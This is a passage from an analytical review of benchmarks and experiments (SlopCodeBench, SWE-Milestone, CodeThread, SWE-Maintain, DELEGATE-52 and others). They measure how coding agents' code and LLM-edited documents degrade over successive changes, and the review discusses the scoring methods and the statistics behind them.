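The figures on how often code got worse support a similar reading. Verbosity rose in about two-thirds of the human repositories, not much less often than in the agents' trajectories. The difference was larger for erosion. Neither measure counts only faults. For example, Hugging Face's `transformers`, a widely used machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.451 because it contains a separate implementation for each family of models.

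### Scores of newer models

Orlanski and colleagues last revised their paper in May 2026. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, had added several stronger models to its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard by late November.

| Model and reasoning setting | Strict score | Core score | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high (best in the paper) | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
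| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 67.9% | $1.25 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | $4.17 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | $7.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The best strict score has risen from 29 to 32 of 196 checkpoints in half a year. Even if the checkpoints were independent, chance could easily produce a difference that small. This is surprisingly little progress, since models improved quickly at most other things over the same period. Agents may still be careless about details. Some of the hidden tests may also check edge cases that nobody could reliably work out from the specification, which would limit how high the score can go.

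Tidiness has changed more than correctness. GPT 6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the human average of 0.19, so agents don't inevitably write bloated code. Its erosion is still well above the human figure, and GPT 6 Sol's is higher than any model's in the paper. At its higher reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 wrote code that was much less eroded, but it cost about four times as much and passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

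We can't tell from the table whether newer models' code decays more slowly, because the leaderboard gives averages over all checkpoints rather than the change from first to last. It also lists 83 percent of GPT 6 Astra's lines as matching wasteful patterns but gives its verbosity as only 16 percent, which is impossible if verbosity includes those lines. The same mismatch appears for every model, so the column is probably mislabelled.

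### Maintaining an existing project

Most programmers inherit a codebase, so other researchers start their agents on real projects. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-CI* from 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories, with the versions in each pair an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents start from the earlier version and try to make it pass the later version's tests. The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

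The agents work in rounds modelled on continuous integration, the practice of testing a project whenever somebody changes it. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. Both agents normally use the same model, and they have at most 20 rounds.

After each round, Chen and colleagues compare the number of passing tests with the number at the start and the number in the human version, which is the target. If 60 tests passed at the start and 100 pass in the human version, an agent that reaches 90 has closed three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. If the number falls below the starting number, they divide the loss by the starting number, so an agent that drops from 60 to 45 scores −0.25.

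Chen and colleagues combine the rounds into an EvoScore, a weighted average in which round i has weight γ^i. If one agent scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 over four rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the first wins by 0.63 to 0.55 when γ = 1, which weights all rounds equally. With γ = 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before, and the second agent wins by 0.73 to 0.61. When they raised γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, and models from the makers of Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose.

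Regressions were common. Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided doing so in more than half. But the programmer agent was not allowed to run tests, whereas agents in ordinary use run them constantly and, as Rahman and colleagues found, catch many of their mistakes that way. A broken test also counted even if the agents repaired it in the next round, so these figures don't show how many tests stayed broken.

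SWE-CI provides only weak evidence that the damage gets worse over time. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but 20 coin tosses give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. For 11 models, each regression also affected fewer tests in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents finish the easy work first and then resort to trial and error on the rest.

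The design makes slow decay hard to see. The goal never changes, so agents spend the later rounds on work they failed to finish earlier. The strongest agents finish early and stop, which leaves the fewest rounds for the models whose long-term behaviour we most want to know about.

Chen and colleagues also compared successful solutions with the human versions. Most of the models followed surface conventions, such as naming rules and line length, better than the developers did. All 20 models did worse on the Maintainability Index, a formula based partly on cyclomatic complexity, and changed fewer lines. The researchers think the developers used the extra lines to improve the code's structure. Some of those lines may belong to other work, since 71 commits usually contain changes that the chosen tests don't cover.

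### The same milestones, one at a time and in sequence

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first published as EvoClaw, includes the comparison that SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI lack. It groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality, and maps the dependencies between them. OpenHands, which makes one of the agent frameworks in the trial, reports in its account of the benchmark, *EvoClaw*, that the projects use five programming languages and cover periods of up to 750 days.

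In the continuous setting, an agent works through a project's milestones on a single codebase, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has finished those it depends on. In the isolated setting, the agent gets each milestone separately and starts from the developers' code. Agents scored over 80 percent on isolated milestones, but the best result in the continuous setting was 38.03 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the milestones from the machine-learning library `scikit-learn`, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 percent in the isolated setting and 21.1 percent in the continuous setting.

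Since the milestones are the same, their difficulty can't explain the drop, which makes this much stronger evidence than a falling score in SlopCodeBench. But the state of the code may not be the only cause, because an agent in the continuous setting also carries a long working session from one milestone to the next. In one run that Deng and colleagues plotted, Claude Code repeatedly had to summarise its own history as it worked through 18 milestones, so some of the drop could come from forgetting.

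The size of the drop also depends on an unusual scoring formula. Recall is the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the old ones it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests and breaks 17 old ones, or 0.3 percent, has a precision of 0.51 and a score of 0.68. If it breaks 170, still under 3 percent, its score is 0.17. One bug that stops a large test file from loading could break that many. So software that mostly works can score 38 percent.

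Deng and colleagues also report the resolve rate, the share of milestones for which every required test passes. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 13.37 percent, and most of the milestones that agents resolved came early or depended on few others. The resolve rate is probably the more relevant number for someone who has to ship the software, but it is strict, since a milestone doesn't count as resolved if even one test among thousands fails.

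Recall and precision show different trends when plotted separately. If an agent does equally well on every milestone, its cumulative total rises in a straight line. Cumulative recall roughly did so, which means the agents kept adding new features at a steady rate, but cumulative precision flattened out for every model. It flattened because the agents left behind broken behaviour faster than they repaired it, as in the simple model when the repair rate is low, and not because they became worse at programming.

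To see how faults spread, the researchers followed each broken test through later milestones in the runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the total as the projects went on. About 57 percent of the failure events traced back to a logic error, where the agent changed the right thing in the wrong way. The other causes were missing pieces and unnecessary changes. Another Claude model assigned these causes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

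Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, make a similar comparison with pull requests, sets of changes that a developer submits for review. Their benchmark, SWE-STEPS, gives agents chains of real pull requests from Python repositories and tracks code health through technical debt and cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow. They report that scoring each pull request in isolation overstates an agent's success by up to 20 percentage points.

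This is the largest gap reported, not the average, and it is still less than half the drop in SWE-Milestone. Different scoring probably explains some of the difference. Another possible reason is that only 48.7 percent of the tasks in SWE-STEPS depend on one another, so an early mistake often doesn't affect later tasks. If that is right, agents may do much less damage in a project whose parts are well separated than in one where most changes build on the previous one.

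### Longer tasks and stronger models

The agents in SWE-Milestone used models from around the start of 2026. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested much newer models on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests with a time limit of two to four hours per request. One task is to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrade it release by release to version 5.5. Some of these upgrades change behaviour that an earlier request required, so the agent has to revise its own work as well as add to it.

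The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8 percent of the steps but completed only 18.5 percent of its attempts at whole tasks. If each step had an independent 56.8 percent chance of success, the model would complete about 1 percent of tasks with eight steps, the median length. It did far better because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, so the gap between the two rates is not by itself evidence that errors accumulate.

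Failures bunch together in the same way across all nine models. The next step passed 70.2 percent of the time after a pass and 14.1 percent of the time after a failure. Inherited faults would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The scoring also contributes, because the tests for most steps check earlier behaviour again, so an agent that never repairs an old fault keeps failing. Zeng and colleagues did not run the steps in isolation, and they list that comparison as future work.

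They do record a clear case of a fault passing from one step to the next. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a library for three-dimensional point data when its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. The agent noticed the discrepancy but accepted it because the previous release's code did the same. It then stopped with more than three hours left.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 61 tasks from 34 repositories. The agents receive new or clearer requirements as they work, along with user feedback on which stated requirements their code still fails. Given both, the strongest of 12 models completed 72.1 percent of the tasks.

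Across the models, however, only 15.4 percent of failed stages recovered within two corrective revisions. That is about 8 percent per revision, if each had the same chance of success. A stage can contain several faults, and the ones that survive the first attempt are probably the hardest, so the repair rate for a typical fault should be higher. Still, the result makes it less likely that agents will reliably fix whatever a test or a user points out to them.

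## The same task on agent-written and human-written code

When an agent fails a task on inherited code, researchers can test whether the difficulty of the task or the quality of the code was the cause by giving the agent the same task on good code. If it fails again, the task was probably too hard. If it succeeds, the inherited code is the likelier cause.

A paired experiment tests each task on two versions of the starting code, keeping the request, agent, tests and time limit the same. One version has developer history, meaning human developers made the earlier changes, and the other has agent history, meaning an agent made those changes instead. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much the agent's earlier work reduces success on later tasks.

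Deng and colleagues came close to this comparison with SWE-Milestone, but their agents carried forward a long working session as well as their own code. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *ChainSWE*. They collected 100 chains of real bug fixes from 54 Python projects, with about three bugs to a chain, and ran seven models on every bug under three conditions. The models solved 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started from the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs, and 36.5 percent when they started from their own earlier fixes with a fresh conversation. Keeping the old conversation as well made almost no difference, at 36.9 percent, so the drop in this experiment came from the state of the code rather than the long session.

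The measured drop probably overstates the real one. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' code. That filter favours tasks that happen to go well from the developers' code, and there was no similar filter for the agents' code.

The failures they describe came from changing too much or too little code. In one project, the developers' fix changed four files, and the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed. In another project, the developers changed five files, while the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. The agent's next fix was correct, but a test failed because the other three files still lacked the changes it relied on.

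The share of whole chains that the models completed fell from 20.0 to 17.0 percent, much less than the share of bugs they solved. To complete a chain from its own code, an agent has to build each fix on correct earlier fixes. If correct agent code were much harder to build on than the developers' code, completed chains should have become much rarer. Most of the additional failures were therefore probably in chains where the agent had already made a mistake. Some may have been automatic, since a bug counts as solved only if all its tests pass, including those for behaviour that should already have worked.

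### Rewriting the same functions

Agent code might be harder to build on even when nothing in it is visibly broken. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with an experiment called CodeThread. They took 1,377 bug reports and feature requests from four existing benchmarks. For each one, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions but kept the names and inputs. An agent then wrote new bodies from a description of the inputs, errors, edge cases and suggested steps.

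The rewritten code had to pass every test that the human version passed. It also had to fail every test for the original request, so that the request still needed doing. The same model then worked on that request in both its own rewrite and the human code.

Patel and colleagues say that a large majority of the cases survived this filter, but their full results include only about 700 of the 1,377 for GLM 4.7 and about 750 for MiniMax M2.5. All four models had usable rewrites for 406 tasks. The reported rates imply these numbers of solved tasks:

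| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on its own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

The average loss was 5.5 points. Averaging the 16 combinations of model and benchmark gives a smaller loss of 3.8 points, but it counts a benchmark with 16 shared tasks as heavily as one with 259. The largest loss in any combination was 13.1 points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks involve long changes across several files. By type of task, the average loss ranged from 4.1 points for bug fixes to 8.2 for refactoring.

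Patel and colleagues ran each task only once from each starting point, so luck decided some of the results. *Change2Task* (2026) shows how many disagreements luck can produce. It compared 2,400 pairs of runs on two supposedly equivalent versions of the same tasks. In 268 pairs (11 percent), the agent solved one version and failed the other, and these split almost evenly, 133 to 135. In CodeThread, 454 pairs disagreed, and in 64.3 percent of them the agent succeeded when it started from the human code. Luck would explain many of these disagreements but not such a lopsided split. Because of luck, we also can't be sure what caused any single disagreement.

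### Differences that the tests missed

Since both versions passed the same tests, Patel and colleagues looked for other differences between them. They fitted a statistical model to 405 of the pairs whose results differed, to see which features were associated with a win for the human code. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and a higher one means the feature was associated with higher odds of a human-code win.

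| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's rewrite changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Follow-on change added more lines on agent code than on human code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models solved the task more often | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |
| Agent's rewrite had higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Agent's rewrite had more deeply nested logic | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |

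If the human code won 60 percent of the disagreements where neither input checks nor error handling had changed, an odds ratio of 1.83 would mean it won about 73 percent of those where either had changed. None of the usual measures of the rewrite's length or complexity predicted the winner. But their intervals are wide, and an agent that follows step-by-step instructions may produce code structured much like the original, so the experiment had little chance of showing the effects of badly structured code.

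The changed checks and error handling are examples of behavioural drift, a small unrequested difference in what code does that its tests do not catch. One human-written C function returned zero to signal to the rest of the program that an operation had failed. The agent's version looked for certain words in the error message and, if it found them, printed the error and carried on. In a TypeScript project, the agent added a property that disabled a menu option, so clicking it no longer opened its dialog box, and all nine tests of the follow-on request failed.

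The agents almost never noticed the drift in their own code. Patel and colleagues examined 262 human-code wins in which the agent's rewrite differed in more than style. In 86 percent of them, the drift remained in full after the follow-on change. The researchers could trace the failing test to the drift in only 54 cases, or 21 percent, and most of the other failures had nothing to do with it. Drift could still explain a larger share of the real effect than of the individual failures, because many of the disagreements must be due to chance, and human-code wins outnumbered agent-code wins by only 130.

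A language model assigned the labels for drift. A human check of 50 labels confirmed 48 of them on the distinction used in the analysis. Relabelling with a second model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

### Three changes in a row

CodeThread leaves out agent code that fails existing tests, although agents often produce such code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, includes it. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, and each episode has three real changes in their original order. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version.

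An agent makes the first change to the developers' code. It then makes the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own, with a fresh session each time. Before running any agents, Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' changes and checked that all the earlier tests still passed, except a few for behaviour the developers later changed on purpose. So if an earlier test fails in an agent's version, the agent's work caused the failure.

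Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results. All ten combinations solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own earlier code than from human-written code, by 5.6 percentage points on average. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points, with a success rate of 33.6 percent on human-written code and 19.6 percent on the agents' own. On the new task alone, the gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

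Both runs start from identical code on the first change, so any difference there should come from luck. The agent-history runs did slightly better on that change, by 1.8 points, so luck is unlikely to explain their later losses.

Pan and colleagues then split the results by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. The table shows, in percentage points, how much better or worse agents did when they started from their own code rather than human-written code, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

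| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task alone | New task and all earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 [−7.2, −4.1] | −14.0 [−16.1, −11.9] |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 [−9.7, −5.6] | −21.9 [−24.5, −19.3] |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 [−4.0, +1.1] | +2.3 [−0.9, +5.5] |
| Passes, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | −1.1 [−3.8, +1.6] | +2.7 [−0.5, +6.1] |

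Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests, and these accounted for nearly all of the loss. Pan and colleagues found no measurable loss where the earlier tests passed.

Most of these inherited failures are probably unfinished work rather than regressions. Agents solved a little over 40 percent of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks began with the first one unsolved. In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step. The developers' starting code always contained a working version of the earlier changes. Much of the 5.6-point loss may therefore come from the added difficulty of building on missing or incorrect work, rather than from the slow decay of working code.

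When agents started with earlier tests failing, they almost never made up for the missing work. Only 1.9 percent of these runs ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7 percent when the same tasks started from developer history. The tests were hidden and nobody asked the agents to repair anything, so they had little chance to do better. A user who noticed that the first request had failed would normally complain before making a second one, but the agents got no such feedback in the setting that produced the 14.0-point figure.

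### Two agents' changes, followed forward

The line-splitting fault mentioned earlier comes from `python_unidiff`, a project that reads files listing changes to code. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. The developers wrapped the string so the program could read it like an open file. The agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings the rest of the program needed, and the hidden tests failed.

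The next task was to let the main constructor accept strings too. Starting from the developers' code, the same agent wrapped the string and passed, but when it started from its own code, it split the string into lines again and failed. The agent could evidently find the right solution, but it followed the wrong example in its own code.

The `CronTab` case, also mentioned earlier, is different because the agent's first change passed its tests. It comes from `parse_crontab`, a project that reads schedules for repeated jobs and relied on Python 2's `xrange` function, which Python 3 had removed in favour of `range`. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, roughly like this:

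```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range
```

The agent instead replaced `xrange` only in the function that the task exercised, which was enough to pass the tests for this task and the next. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. By then, the file contained newer code that used `xrange` in other places. The agent solved the task in the developers' version, where the definition at the top of the file covered this code. In the agent's own version, `xrange` was undefined, and eight of the ten tests failed in code unrelated to weekdays.

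However, this example is weaker evidence against the agent than it seems. The project's own developers wrote the newer code, and they used `xrange` because their version defined it. In a real project, anyone adding that code to the agent's version would have seen it fail immediately. It is also unclear how the code got into the agent's version, since the benchmark is supposed to leave out the developers' intermediate changes and carry forward only the agent's.

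### Why the two studies seem to disagree

CodeThread includes only agent code that passes the existing tests and still finds a loss of about 4 to 5.5 points. In SWE-Maintain, agent code that passes the earlier tests shows a loss of 1.1 points when only the new task is scored and a gain of 2.7 points when the earlier tests count too.

The two studies' results for the new task alone are compatible, because the interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6. But CodeThread also requires existing behaviour to keep working, so its score is closer to the stricter one in SWE-Maintain. The interval for that stricter score rules out a loss of more than half a point. If the small advantage that agent history had at the first change carried over to the later ones, subtracting it would reduce the 2.7-point gain to 0.9. That would narrow the disagreement between the studies but not remove it.

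The clean group in SWE-Maintain may make agents' code look better than it is. The benchmark's tests often require the names and inputs that the developers chose, and 26 percent of the inherited failures involved missing names, missing attributes or mismatched inputs. Some of that code may have worked under a different name. Without it, the remaining agent code is more like the developers' code and so suits later tests written for that code. CodeThread gives agents the names and inputs from the start, so its filter does not select for this similarity. However, mismatched names can't explain the whole loss outside SWE-Maintain's clean group, because agents still solved 4.4 percentage points fewer new tasks where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

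Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin also object that Pan and colleagues selected the clean group instead of creating it by repairing randomly chosen repositories. An agent that solved the first task may understand that project unusually well, so the result doesn't show how much a repair would help the other two-thirds. CodeThread also selects code that passes tests, so this kind of selection alone doesn't explain why the two studies differ.

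A likelier reason is that CodeThread makes the agent rewrite the functions that the next request concerns, so any drift is in code the agent must then work with. In SWE-Maintain, only 61 percent of the later tasks change a file that an earlier task changed, and 55 of the 200 are functionally independent of the earlier ones. If drift hurt only in shared files, CodeThread's 5.5-point loss would shrink to about 3.4 points in SWE-Maintain.

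The filters also differ in how they treat agent code that already implements part of the next task. CodeThread discards any rewrite that passes even one test for the next request, while SWE-Maintain discards only rewrites that pass all of them, so it keeps partial implementations. Keeping this code seemed to help agents with the next task. When their earlier change had touched functions that the task needed, they were more likely to succeed starting from their own code where they had failed starting from the developers' code.

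The two studies also tested different models. In CodeThread, GPT-5 lost nothing, while GLM 4.7 accounted for nearly half of the total loss. SWE-Maintain tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Newer models may cause less drift or cope with it better, but this is a guess because neither study ran the other's models.

Developer history could also have an unfair advantage in both studies, because models may have seen the projects' public code and later fixes during training, and a remembered fix fits the developers' code better than the agent's. Pan and colleagues answer that this should also have produced a loss in their clean group, but it did not. That is a reasonable answer for their benchmark, but it doesn't rule out the same advantage in CodeThread, which uses different tasks and models.

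The two studies suggest that agent code is usually about as good a starting point as human code if it does the same thing. Passing the existing tests is good evidence that it does, but not proof, and any differences the tests miss matter most when the next change builds on them.

### Untidy code or broken behaviour

Trivedi and Schmitt changed only the tidiness of the code, which neither of these studies did. The two repositories in each of their pairs behaved identically. For some pairs, an agent made the messier version by merging helper functions into larger ones, duplicating logic and adding dead code, and it had to keep the tests passing throughout. They aimed most of the tasks at the places where the two versions differed most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the messier code.

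Cleaner code still helped with changes that spanned several modules. The agent read 10.7 percent fewer tokens and returned about half as often to files it had already edited. Cleaner code saved no tokens on changes inside one very complex function or class. Cleanup had often split that code into smaller pieces in more places, which the agent then had to find and read.

Pass rates were already above 90 percent, so cleaner code could not have raised them much. Harder tasks might show a difference. Each task was also a single change, so the experiment couldn't test what happens as untidiness builds up.

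Pan and colleagues looked for the same effect in their clean group. They compared the agent's earlier change with the developers' version on six properties, including size and complexity. None predicted the cases in which agents succeeded from developer history but failed from their own. But there were only 36 such cases, and the interval for complexity is so wide that a typical increase could multiply the odds of such a failure by five or cut them by almost 90 percent. Simpler changes were associated with more of the opposite cases, in which agents succeeded only from agent history.

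The evidence therefore suggests that broken or missing behaviour is the main cause of the harm measured over one to three changes. We can conclude much less from it about longer histories, such as the eight checkpoints over which erosion and verbosity rose in SlopCodeBench. Untidy code can also cause broken behaviour later. The shop's copied discount rule did no harm until an agent changed only one copy, so a paired test before then would have found nothing wrong. An experiment that stops after two or three changes will miss most such cases.

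### When people inherit the code

All these comparisons use an agent for the later task, but people may have different problems with agent code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with human maintainers. In late 2024, volunteers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the solutions that passed their tests to new volunteers, who had to extend them without AI. Nearly all participants were professional developers.

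Among the 75 people who completed the second task, those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The two groups' finished code had almost the same average quality score, 8.49 against 8.44 out of 10, and the same median test coverage.

Of the people who inherited AI-assisted code, 55 percent made an already complex function worse, compared with 31 percent of the others. The first group also removed such functions more often, which may be why the average score hardly changed.

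The experiment could have missed a real effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people for the second task. With 75, they had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers had to rely largely on those people's own estimates of their working time. Two-thirds of the people assigned to the second task never submitted a valid solution, so the times leave out anyone who gave up because of the code.

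The tools also differed from today's agents. The first group mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer read and steered the work before anyone else took it over. The result is reassuring about code that people write with AI assistance, but it provides little evidence about code that no person has read.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested people who had worked with coding agents and then had to extend the resulting code without them. They did so more successfully than people who had worked without an agent, apparently because their initial code was more correct. When the analysis controlled for initial accuracy, the agent users did worse. They also understood their code less well, though they understood it better when the agent had written simpler code. Agent code that works may therefore still be harder for people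 to change, because they have to learn what it does first.

That effect could matter a great deal, because people still do most of the maintenance on agent-written code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that human developers made 85.7 percent of the later modifications to code written by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, and 88.6 percent of those to agent code written under human supervision. Some of those people may have used AI without recording it, but counting commits that named an agent as co-author as agent work lowered the overall human share only from 87.7 to 83.7 percent. CodeThread did not test people working on agent code, because Patel and colleagues could not recruit enough developers to do every task.

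## Documents edited many times over

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, measures how much of a document remains intact after a model edits it 20 times and nobody checks the results. Its documents come from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. The paired experiments cover only code and stop after two or three changes.

### The round trip

Researchers normally score an edit by comparing the result with a correct version. DELEGATE-52 contains 2,125 edits, and writing a correct version for each would require experts in dozens of fields. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse.

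One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the second is to merge the files back into one, in date order. A model that follows both perfectly returns the original ledger, so any meaningful difference is damage, and nobody has to work out what the separate files should have contained.

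The model receives each instruction in a fresh session, so it merges the files without having seen the original ledger. When an edit would destroy information, the instruction also requires the model to save that information in another file. For example, if the model has to reorder a document's sections, it also has to save the original order.

The next round trip starts from whatever the model returned, and ten round trips make 20 edits. The reconstruction score after k edits is

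RS@k = sim(original document, document after k/2 round trips)

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, usually given as a percentage. A character-by-character comparison would penalise harmless changes, so Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that extracts a document's contents and compares those. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, while changing it to 800 g costs a lot. Simpler methods were poor substitutes. When GPT 5.4 judged the similarity of documents of roughly equal length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in these scores.

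A model could score well by ignoring both instructions and returning the original untouched. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It found that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8 percent of them, and only part in 16.7 percent. A half-finished edit is easier to undo, so the scores probably overstate the models' performance slightly.

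### How much survived

The benchmark has 310 environments. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten edits, and some distractor files, which cover a related topic but are irrelevant to the edits. In the main experiment, the 19 models had no tools. They received all the files as text and wrote out the changed ones in full. The table shows the average reconstruction score for six of the models, in percent.

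| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Scores fell by an average of about 25 percent for the three best models and about 50 percent for all 19. A 25 percent drop in score doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

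A short test would have missed much of this. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip. That is just under 3 points per edit, a loss a busy user might not notice. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were nearly 16 points apart after ten.

Results varied greatly by type of document. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 percent after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 were ready for Python, the only field where most were. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready for 11 of the 52 fields. In single round-trip tests, GPT 5.2 did somewhat better on repetitive, highly structured documents and somewhat worse on ordinary prose.

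Longer documents degraded more. In a separate test on five fields, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent on documents of about 10,000. Removing distractor files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8 percent.

### A few large losses

Average scores fall smoothly, but the scores of individual documents mostly fall in sudden drops. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused 80 to 98 percent of the total loss, depending on the model. Between them, documents often lost almost nothing in a round trip.

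For GPT 5.4, 55 percent of the runs had at least one critical failure. By the paper's figures, those runs lost about 48 points each to critical failures, while the other 45 percent lost only small amounts at a time. Few runs therefore ended near the average of 71.5 percent, and a user who handed over one document for 20 edits would probably get back something either close to the original or badly damaged.

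A critical failure can also be many small mistakes made at once. A botched merge could put small errors into 50 ledger entries, and the score would show a single large drop. The score also doesn't indicate which of the two edits caused the damage.

Laban and colleagues also divided the losses into deletion, where content is missing, and corruption, where it is present but wrong. They did this by counting elements such as ledger entries. If 95 of 100 entries come back and the score is 80 percent, deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and corruption for the other 15. A model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the count unchanged, so this method records some deletions as corruption.

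Deletion made up 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Multiplying these shares by the total losses implies that corruption accounted for roughly 20 to 27 points in each of the four models, so the stronger models did not clearly corrupt more. The estimate is rough because the breakdown covers only 38 of the 52 fields, and content that a weak model has deleted can't also be corrupted. But it suggests that the stronger models did better mainly by deleting less.

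The remaining errors are harder to catch. A ledger that has lost half its entries is visibly shorter, but a reader has to check the figures to find a wrong amount.

### Whether the damage compounds

Laban and colleagues say that errors compound over long interactions. This could mean only that losses add up, or that early damage makes later damage worse, as can happen when faults in code are copied.

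We can test the second meaning against a simple baseline, in which every round trip destroys the same share of what is left. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3 percent after the first round trip, so the baseline predicts 0.943^10, or 55.6 percent, after ten. The model kept 71.5 percent. Its first round trip removed 5.7 percent of the remaining score, its fifth 3.2 percent and its tenth 0.8 percent. Losses still added up, but all 19 models finished above the level their first round trip predicts, so their losses slowed on average.

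They didn't stop, though. In a longer experiment, GPT 5.4 had 72.9 percent left after 20 edits and 58.7 percent after 100. Repair can make the damage level off, as in the earlier model of accumulating inconsistencies, but nobody asks the LLM in DELEGATE-52 to look for old errors, so it would fix them only by chance.

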